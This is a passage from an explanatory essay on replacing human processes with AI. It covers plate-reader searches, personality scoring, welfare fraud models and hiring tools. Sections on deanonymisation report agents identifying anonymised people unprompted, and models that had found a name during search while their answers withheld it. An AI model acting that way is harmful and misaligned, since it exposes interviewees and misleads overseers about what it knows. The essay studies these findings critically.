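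The best-known supplier, Flock Safety, has cameras in more than 5,000 communities, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Most of its customers share their data, so one officer can search thousands of local networks at once.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation analysed millions of these searches, using logs in which officers must give a reason. EFF (2026) found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches in fifteen months to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up more than half of their searches, and some covered over 5,800 networks. Police elsewhere searched for plates in connection with job applications, and officers at 26 agencies did so over noise complaints. The logs are imperfect evidence, since the police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, said an officer who typed "Employment Background"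 had actually been looking into a possible breach of a protective order. But Buford's officials confirmed the residency checks and defended them as a way to stop fraud.

Other searches were more political. 404 Media reported in 2025 that local police were running searches on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration agency. EFF found that police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 networks for a Tennessee car and gave the reason as "protest veh." In a few protest-related searches elsewhere, officers were investigating threats against protesters. According to EFF, a Texas sheriff's office also searched data from more than 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of managing her own abortion. Flock Safety replies that each customer owns its data and that helping immigration officials is "a local decision".

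Function creep can happen without anyone running a search. The cameras compare license plates with lists from the FBI, and EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one of the lists in use across the country targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. The cameras check plates against this list the same way they check for stolen cars, and a town that approved the cameras may never have seen the list.

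Some officers have abused the system. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 *The Washington Post* had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised use, often by men spying on wives, girlfriends or exes. In San Jose, California, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. An audit can catch an officer who tracks his ex-wife, because he is breaking his department's rules, but an auditor who examined the Buford searches would find an honest reason typed in the box and a school district that approved of it.

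Recent controls deal better with abuse than with function creep. *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026) describes the company's attempt to calm fears of police misuse. In Missouri, the governor ordered police to state a "legitimate purpose" for each search, audit searches monthly and delete records after 30 days unless an active investigation needs them. The order still leaves room for function creep, because a legitimate purpose can be unrelated to car theft. Thirty days is also slightly longer than the tracking in *Jones*, though plate readers record a car only when it passes a camera. Wyoming lawmakers considered a bill that would require police to delete records within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. Police could still use the cameras to spot a stolen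 car, but not to see where everyone else drove last month. The bill would therefore bring police much closer to the baseline process.

Police can also draw new conclusions from the stored records. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes an algorithm that flags drivers based on their origin, destination and route. Agents have stopped, searched and sometimes arrested people as a result. The Border Patrol also had access to plate data from other police agencies and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Officers can't confirm that a route is suspicious the way they can confirm that a car is stolen, by checking with its owner.

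Flock sells similar features to local police. The ACLU quotes the company's promise to help departments "detect patterns of suspicious activity" across cities and states. In August 2026, Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reported on a tool that uses people's driving habits. ACLU lawyer Chad Marlow objected that officers seemed to face no limits on what they could ask the tool, so they could have it look for criminal patterns without suspecting anyone of a crime.

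### Personality from a job interview

An employer that records interviews for managers to watch later can also have software analyse the recordings. The software might score an applicant's conscientiousness, or estimate from her voice and face whether she is depressed. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes studies that combine speech, facial expressions and physiological signals to assess mental health, and it calls for systematic validation of personality inference before any clinical use. American employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making a job offer, but a health score would give them such information without their asking.

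The evidence that language models can judge personality is weak. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Participants also rated their own personalities on a standard ten-item questionnaire. Three language models read the transcripts and tried to predict the ratings. The best-predicted item was "tends to be lazy", with a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

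Suppose an employer used that score to pick the less lazy half of its applicants. If both the score and the trait followed a normal distribution, about 59% of the people it picked would belong in that half, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies of written text that found correlations of up to about 0.40, and a correlation that high would raise the figure to 63%.

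The transcripts were not from job interviews, and newer models may do better. A ten-item questionnaire is also a rough measure, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Zhu and colleagues found that a model gave almost the same scores each time they ran it on the same transcripts. That should worry anyone who buys such software, because a vendor could truthfully advertise it as consistent and a buyer could easily take that to mean accurate. Even an accurate personality score would be only a proxy for how well someone does the job.

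Applicants have started to challenge these inferences in court, mostly under laws written for older technology. In *Baker v. CVS Health*, an applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain broke a Massachusetts law against lie detectors in hiring by using software to analyse his recorded interview for signs of honesty. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024, and the parties later settled. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, two applicants argue that a vendor's profiles of job seekers are consumer reports. If so, American credit reporting law would give applicants a right to see their profiles and dispute mistakes, so this claim seems the more promising of the two for other applicants. Neither case has established whether such scores are accurate.

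### What a model can work out from ordinary text

Language models are much better at inferring facts than personality. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time after commercial software had removed all the place names it could find, down from 86%.

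The researchers determined the correct answers by careful reading, so these figures measure agreement with a human reader more than accuracy. The main change was in cost and speed. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models worked at a hundredth of the human cost and 240 times as fast.

By 2026 models could also find the person's name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took data on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of the users correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and declined to name most of the rest, at $1 to $4 per user. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

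An agent may identify people even when nobody asks it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an anonymised source and another that shared some details with it. When asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Telling the agents to respect privacy reduced this, but also made them worse at the task.

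The newest test suggests that deleting names gives little protection to people with a public profile. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), a model wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people's web pages, and the strongest models identified the person behind 47–48% of them. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts that models had identified, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of the sample. Telling models to protect privacy worked better, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

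Real transcripts are probably harder to match to people. Wen and Li examined 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). The true number may be higher, since they had no list of participants to check against. Still, a hospital or welfare agency that published interviews years ago may have approved the release because identifying anyone would have taken an investigator days, which may no longer be true even if the file hasn't changed.

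Greater accuracy would therefore reduce the harm from personality scores, which hurt applicants mainly when they are wrong, but increase the harm to anonymous interviewees, who are hurt when they are correctly identified.

### Investigators and recruiters have always drawn inferences

People also draw new conclusions from existing information without AI. A detective infers from a muddy car where a suspect has been, and a recruiter decides within minutes that an applicant seems reliable. A former police chief of Ridgeland, Mississippi, made a similar point about licence-plate readers, comparing them to an officer at the roadside with "a pen and a notepad". EFF replies that Ridgeland has more than 50 cameras, one for every 500 residents, and access to tens of thousands more.

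The chief's comparison is fair for one camera. It is also a partial objection to the studies of personality, because Zhu and colleagues did not test recruiters, whose impressions may be no better than the models'. Lermen and colleagues accept that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues as their agent, but attribute the new danger to lower costs.

Besides the cost, the starting point of an investigation has changed. A detective usually needs a reason to look at somebody, whereas SyRI started with a whole neighbourhood and generated reasons to look at particular residents. Impressions can also last longer. A recruiter's impression of an applicant usually affects one vacancy and then fades, but if software turns it into a score, a manager filling another job can use it next year without knowing how weak the evidence was. An applicant who senses that a recruiter thinks she is shy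 can try to change his mind during the interview, but she can't challenge a score she doesn't know about.

### Testing a new conclusion or a new use

Under the purpose limitation principle in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and generally may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. A benefits agency that holds an address to send payments could probably also use it to send a reminder, but would find it much harder to justify giving the address to a school.

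This test works best against function creep, provided the original purpose was narrow. If an agency gives its purpose as "preventing fraud", almost any new calculation about a claimant will fit. The judges in the SyRI case found the law's purpose specific enough on its own and objected only when they considered it together with the amount of data.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests and published much of the information online, including the names of their partners. Readers can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. By the same reasoning, an interview recording probably becomes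 health data when an employer uses it to look for depression.

The difficulty is deciding when a possible inference makes data sensitive. A number-plate reader outside a clinic or a mosque also collects data that someone could use to infer a driver's illness or religion, and if every such possibility counts, very little data is ordinary. The ruling also does not help an applicant whom software has labelled lazy, because laziness is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive subjects.

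Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed to fill that gap in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Their right would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person affected could then challenge it. An employer relying on a correlation of 0.27 would struggle to show that its method is reliable. An agent that correctly names an anonymous interviewee would meet the reliability requirement, but its user would still have to explain why the interview was an acceptable basis for identifying her. The proposal is not law, and regulators would have to decide how reliable an inference must be.

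The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a broader test, which she calls contextual integrity and sets out in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people expect information to move according to the norms of the setting in which they gave it, so a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not her employer. To examine a new practice, one describes who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what it contains and on what condition it moves. One then compares this with the established practice. For licence plates, the comparison looks like this:

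| | Stolen-car check | School residency search |
|---|---|---|
| Who the information is about | Whoever is driving a listed car | A pupil's family |
| Who sends it | The local police camera | Police networks across the country |
| Who receives it | An officer looking for the car | School police |
| What it contains | One sighting | The places and times at which cameras saw the family's car |
| On what condition it moves | Somebody reported the car stolen | An officer typed a reason |

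Every row has changed, which in Nissenbaum's method creates a presumption against the new practice. It can still be justified, depending on who gains, who loses, and whether it serves the aims of the setting. Buford has a real interest in keeping its school places for residents. But the residency search can also show when a family visits a doctor or a place of worship, and the district could ask for a lease or a utility bill instead, so the search isn't justified. A nationwide search for a kidnapped child's car would change most of the same rows, but it would probably be justified, because the danger is serious and such documents wouldn't help find the child.

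The method depends on knowing the established norms, but people can disagree about them or get used to worse ones. If every district searched plates for ten years, parents might come to expect it. Nissenbaum's second step partly guards against this, because a familiar practice can still fail when someone asks whom it harms and what it is for. A town can also protect itself by writing down the left-hand column when it buys the cameras, before people get used to the right-hand one.

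## Different mistakes at the same error rate

An AI system can use the same data as the process it replaces to draw the same kind of conclusion for the same purpose, and still harm different people. This is because two systems with the same error rate can make mistakes in different cases. An error rate is an average over everyone the process handles, so a vendor who promises that its software is as accurate as the agency's staff hasn't said who will get the wrong decisions.

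### Two processes that are both 95% accurate

Suppose an agency checks the earnings of 1,000 claimants, 900 with steady wages and 100 whose hours change every week. None of them owes anything, so every debt notice is a mistake. Officers send 50 notices, mostly because of slips such as misreading a payslip, which could happen with any file.

| Officers | Claimants | Wrong notices | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
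| Steady wages | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Irregular hours | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The agency then buys software that also sends 50 wrong notices, but mostly because it handles irregular pay badly.

| Software | Claimants | Wrong notices | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Irregular hours | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The software is better for nine claimants in ten and nine times worse for the rest, but an official who compares only the bottom rows will conclude that nothing has changed. The Ombudsman compared Robodebt with the manual process using one overall percentage for each, so the comparison could not have revealed a shift like this.

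The harm probably rises too, even though the number of mistakes doesn't. People with irregular hours tend to have less savings, so the same wrong debt hurts them more. The software may also send wrong notices to the same 45 people every year until somebody changes it. If officers' mistakes are random and the agency runs the check once a year, only about one claimant in 8,000 will get a wrong notice three years running.

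To find the problem, the agency has to break its results down by the right characteristic. If its files don't record whose hours vary, it can compare men with women and young with old and still miss the problem.

### Ten employers and one screening tool

Correlated errors are mistakes that fall on the same cases across several decisions or decision-makers, as with the repeated notices. They are more serious in hiring, because most applicants depend on being able to apply to another employer.

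Take a suitable applicant who applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects suitable people 30% of the time. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is:

**0.3 × 0.3 × … (ten times) = 0.0000059, or about 6 in a million**

If all ten employers use the same tool, and it gives the same answer every time, they will all reject her or all accept her. The chance that all ten reject her is then 0.3, or 300,000 in a million. In both cases, the error rate is 30% and applicants get three rejections on average. An auditor who visited only one employer would find no difference between the two cases.

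A few independent employers make a large difference. If nine of the ten share the tool and one decides for itself, the number of applicants rejected by every employer falls from 300,000 in a million to 90,000. If five share it and five decide for themselves, the number falls to 729. The baseline of 6 in a million is unrealistically low, though, because recruiters don't decide independently either. Many dislike the same career gaps and admire the same universities.

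Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a tool can hurt employers too. In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same pool, and each can use either a common algorithm or its own recruiter. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single recruiter, the firms can end up with worse employees overall when they all use it, because nobody independently assesses the people it ranked too low. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, since the firm gains from the accuracy and bears only part of the harm.

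In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary rejection becomes a serious moral wrong when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a large share of the available jobs. An arbitrary rejection by one employer is not, in itself, such a wrong. Their argument doesn't depend on race, age or any other protected characteristic. For example, a tool might mark down people who list their employers in an unusual order, and an audit that compared demographic groups would not reveal this.

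In *Picking on the Same Person?*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, will tend to fail the same people even if the systems are not identical. Their experiments with several kinds of machine learning gave this idea some support.

### How often language models err together

Employers who buy from different vendors may still get tools that make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both had got wrong and measured how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs matched about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among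 the three wrong answers. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An employer that replaces an old model with a more accurate one may therefore make fewer mistakes but find that its competitors also make a larger share of them.

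The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and found that the models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways. This evidence is weaker than the multiple-choice results, because if the person who labelled a résumé misjudged it, every model that rated it correctly would appear to make the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a related problem that the multiple-choice results don't have. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where the error is the forecast minus what happened. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on that measure, only because neither knew what would happen.

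Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. Using different vendors therefore excludes far fewer applicants than sharing one model, but far more than random ranking. Some of the excluded 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would reject.

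In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied which applicants several models reject together. They gave ten models a vacancy and two invented career profiles and asked which person to call for an interview. They changed the name and graduation date on one profile to vary the applicant's apparent race, sex and age without changing the qualifications. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. By that standard, about 1% of applicants would be excluded if a coin toss decided each model's preference, and half would be excluded if all ten models were identical.

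The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The earlier versions excluded 5.6% of applicants and the later ones 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the later versions giving more weight to how well a profile matched the job, not from demographic bias. This made them agree more often about which candidate was weaker, which is not necessarily a mistake.

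The effect of age is harder to defend. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger applicants with otherwise identical profiles. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, whereas shifts on race and sex came largely from one or two unusual models. These were fairly small models that read short synthetic profiles, so the percentages may not hold for commercial hiring tools. But a firm that tested only its own model could have found at most a modest preference for younger people, and could not have learned that its competitors' models had the same preference.

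### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

*Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring case from the first section, is the best-known legal test of this problem. In 2023, Mobley sued Workday, the one supplier shared by the many companies he had applied to. He alleges that its tools blocked more than 100 of his applications before any employer had considered them (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

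Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, and in July she ruled that the main claims could proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed him to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over forty across the United States. Workday objected that these people had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs at companies that used its software in different ways. Lin decided that they had enough in common because each claimed to have competed under the same recommendation system. A court can decide for all of them at once whether that system puts older people at a disadvantage.

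In 2026, Workday again asked the court to dismiss claims concerning disability discrimination and California employment law, and in June the judge refused, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that position "odd" for a Californian company, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

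A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. If an applicant has a 2% chance of an interview with each application and every employer decides independently, there is a 13% chance that 100 applications will produce no interviews. With a 5% chance each time, that falls to 0.6%. Many thousands of people have probably sent out 100 applications without success, and some of them were never screened by an algorithm. Comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications across many employers would provide better evidence. Only Workday is likely to have access to enough of those records. The case matters even before a verdict partly because a plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can ask the court to make the company hand over evidence.

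### Recruiters disagree, and not always usefully

The independence that protects applicants can also make decisions inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that professionals who should reach the same answer often don't. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the average of the two prices, so if one underwriter set a premium of $10,000, another might set it at $17,600. Customers didn't know that their price depended on which underwriter handled their file.

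Inconsistency doesn't cancel out bias, either. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent fictitious applications to big American employers. The employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, and the gap varied widely between employers. An applicant could escape a biased employer by applying elsewhere, but anyone who wanted to end the discrimination would have had to deal with many companies with different managers and habits.

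A shared flaw may be easier to find and fix, as the challenge to South Africa's bank check suggested. In the earnings example, an agency that discovers the software's problem with irregular hours can send those 100 claims to officers, who would make about 5 mistakes instead of the software's 45. It can't do the same for random mistakes, because it can't tell in advance which claims they will affect.

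Kim and colleagues found a further benefit in a simulated market where 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When every firm used the same model, the people who found work got jobs they ranked higher, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. Having time to apply everywhere also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random.

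The benefit goes only to people the model favours. Average job quality was calculated only for people who were hired, and in every version of the market 30 people got no job. Sharing a model doesn't increase that number, but it can leave the same people without a job every time the market runs. The finding about extra applications is bad for them, because applying more no longer helps much.

The value of independence therefore depends on whether a person can try again. A job applicant can, so disagreement between employers gives her further chances. A welfare claimant deals with one agency, and if its officers disagree, her result depends on which officer she is assigned. Kahneman and his co-authors were mainly concerned with disagreement inside a single organisation, where their case is strongest. Their argument is a good reason for a welfare agency to want consistent decisions, but a poor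 reason for a whole industry to use the same screening tool.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested whether software could screen welfare applications more accurately and fairly than its staff and, unusually, it also measured the staff's performance. When someone applied for benefits, a caseworker looked for irregularities and could send the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check, a machine-learning model, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and be right about a larger share of them.

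The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, sex and age. They also published far more about the system than most governments do, which allowed journalists to analyse it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

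| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was far more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position, although the model's overall error rates look nearly fair. The percentages above imply that it was wrong about roughly 40% of Dutch applicants and 42% of non-Dutch applicants. Its mistakes about Dutch applicants were more often missed problems, which cost the city money and spared the applicant a visit.

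The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, because a larger share of the non-Dutch group in these data was labeled "worth investigating". When two groups differ in this way, an imperfect model that gives equal results for them on one of these measures will generally give unequal results on another, so someone has to choose which measure to equalize. Amsterdam chose the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The label itself was open to dispute, because it came from staff, and the city admitted that they had applied it subjectively.

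When the city measured its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, so replacing the caseworkers with it would have moved the burden of wrongful flags from one set of people to another.

Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in the model's training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had merited investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap nearly disappeared, but the correction widened the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong. It also worsened an existing bias against full-time parents, which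 the city had not looked for. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, this time against women and Dutch nationals. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

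The city's own project summary, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. Pulitzer Center's article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, which made a direct comparison impossible. The system's official Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, supports Lighthouse. It describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them, so they were not making a separate first judgement.

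It is reasonable to call the bias results inconclusive, because the pilot was too small to show whether the bias had really reversed. For example, if half the 1,600 applicants were women, the model might have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the project, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

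Stopping was the right decision on this evidence, because the city had promised to show that the model was fair and couldn't. But the city then went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured, and nobody had ever asked them to show that they were fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

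Smart Check supports the claim that software's flaws are easier to find, but not that they are easier to fix. The team found the first bias before the model had affected anyone, and discovered the caseworkers' bias only because they needed something to compare the model with. Fixing the model was harder, because each correction changed who was wrongly flagged.

### When the replacement writes text

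Amsterdam could count mistakes because Smart Check gave each application one of two labels. A city might replace Smart Check with general-purpose AI that reads the file and writes a paragraph about the applicant. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that evidence about the old tool would then be almost useless for judging the new one.

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, start with how people build narrow tools, which perform a single task. Developers must decide what counts as a correct answer before they can train such a tool, so they can calculate its error rate and compare groups. A written assessment has no such standard. Every sentence may be true while the paragraph leaves out the fact that mattered. It might describe one man as "aggressive" and another, who behaved the same way, as "distressed". Findings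 about one use of general-purpose AI also provide little evidence about the next, because a new prompt creates a new task. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for particular police tasks.

Relins and Birks's argument is too broad, because general-purpose AI doesn't have to produce open-ended text. Kim and colleagues scored language models on multiple-choice answers and résumé ratings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* scored them on forecasts. Bone and colleagues made each model choose between two applicants 121,600 times and measured its bias by race, sex and age, the kind of breakdown that Relins and Birks consider lost. If a benefits agency asks a language model only whether to flag a claim, it can count the wrong flags for each group, as Amsterdam did.

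They also make narrow tools sound more dependable than they are. Smart Check was a very narrow tool, yet its test results did not predict what happened with new applicants a year later. Test results may not apply to new cases even when everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake.

But Relins and Birks are right that evidence about the earlier tool doesn't carry over to the new one. Even if the old model and the language model each wrongly flag 5% of claimants, they may flag different people, so the city would have to measure the language model's errors from scratch. Relins and Birks also give a good reason not to rely on scores alone. They cite Rein (2025), who gave models programming tasks with automatic checks and found that code that passed the checks was often still unfit for use. Newer models may do better, but a check can only catch the faults it was designed to catch.

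The gap matters most when a system produces both a label and an explanation. Suppose the model correctly flags a claim but adds that the claimant "appears to have concealed" a second job, when she had reported it late. An evaluation that scored only the flag would count this as a success, even though the investigator who visits her also reads the mistaken explanation.

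## When a replacement really is equivalent, and how to test it

Sometimes an organisation can hand a task to software and reasonably keep the old approval. Suppose a public pension office works out each new pension with a formula in the statute:

**final salary × complete years of service ÷ 60 = annual pension**

The employer certifies a retiring member's salary and years of service, and the member confirms both in writing. Ruth earned $48,000 and served 30 years, so she gets $24,000 a year. An officer with a calculator has done this for about 3,000 people a year, and the office now wants a program to do it. It is reasonable to assume the task will stay the same here because the following conditions hold.

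| Condition | In the pension office | A change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is fully specified | The statute gives the formula and defines both terms | A new law counts career breaks "where reasonable" |
| The inputs stay the same | Certified figures, confirmed by the member | The program takes years of service from tax records |
| The use stays the same | The office pays the pension | Employers use the program to find staff whose pensions are about to become expensive |
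| The volume is bounded | About 3,000 people retire each year | The office recalculates 90,000 existing pensions overnight and demands repayments |
| Errors are visible and reversible | The letter shows both figures, and the office repays any shortfall | The letter shows only the total |
| The route of appeal survives | An officer can correct a wrong figure | An officer can only run the program again |
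| Somebody measured the old process | An audit found 12 errors in 1,000 calculations | Nobody knows how often officers were wrong |

If even one condition fails, the replacement is no longer equivalent. Suppose the office takes years of service from tax records, and those records are missing four of Ruth's years. The program then gives her $20,800 a year, which is $3,200 less than she should get. The formula, the software and the number of cases are the same as before, and a tester who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

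The conditions favour rule-based software. An auditor can check a program by reading its formula. A language model might well do this sum correctly every time, but the office would have to test whether it did. Most of the systems in the earlier sections fail several of the conditions. A system that fails some of them can still match or outperform the process it replaced, but the organisation needs evidence from results to show that it does.

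### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The strongest favourable evidence of this kind comes from hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to be interviewed by an AI voice agent and 13,557 by a human recruiter. The rest could choose either.

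The agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI, then followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants who completed the interview took a language and analytical test. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
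| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are relative increases of 12%, 18% and 17%. Of the firm's own recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% had predicted higher. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in job starts, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from about 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, so the firm can be fairly sure that AI interviews did not reduce job starts.

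The AI interviews led to more people starting work, but among those who started, about 82% were still there a month later in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among candidates who accepted an offer and started. In the paper, that 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

A month is also a short time to judge a hire, although the firm itself uses this measure because call centres lose staff so quickly. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They attribute the gains to interviews that were more consistent across applicants but still responded to what each person said.

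So the results were at least as good, but the task had changed. Transcripts show that human recruiters ended about 25% of interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the job, while the AI agent did so in about 7%. Recruiters also relied less on the interview when they had not conducted it, and gave more weight to the language test. After an AI interview, a given rise in the applicant's interview score increased the chance of an offer by 30% to 50% less than after a human interview, depending on the statistical controls. Recruiters took longer to decide as well, and among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median wait between interview and offer grew from 2.6 days to 6.7.

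If someone approved the old process because the decision-maker had spoken to the applicant, that approval no longer applies. The new process can also fail in new ways, and an average gain doesn't help an applicant whose call crashes. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because of a technical fault.

The offer rate is weaker evidence than job starts or retention because it depends much more on the recruiter's opinion, and recruiters knew whether a person or an AI had conducted each interview. They made more offers after AI interviews even though those applicants scored slightly lower on the language test. The AI interviews may have brought out strengths that the test missed, or recruiters may judge people they have met more harshly.

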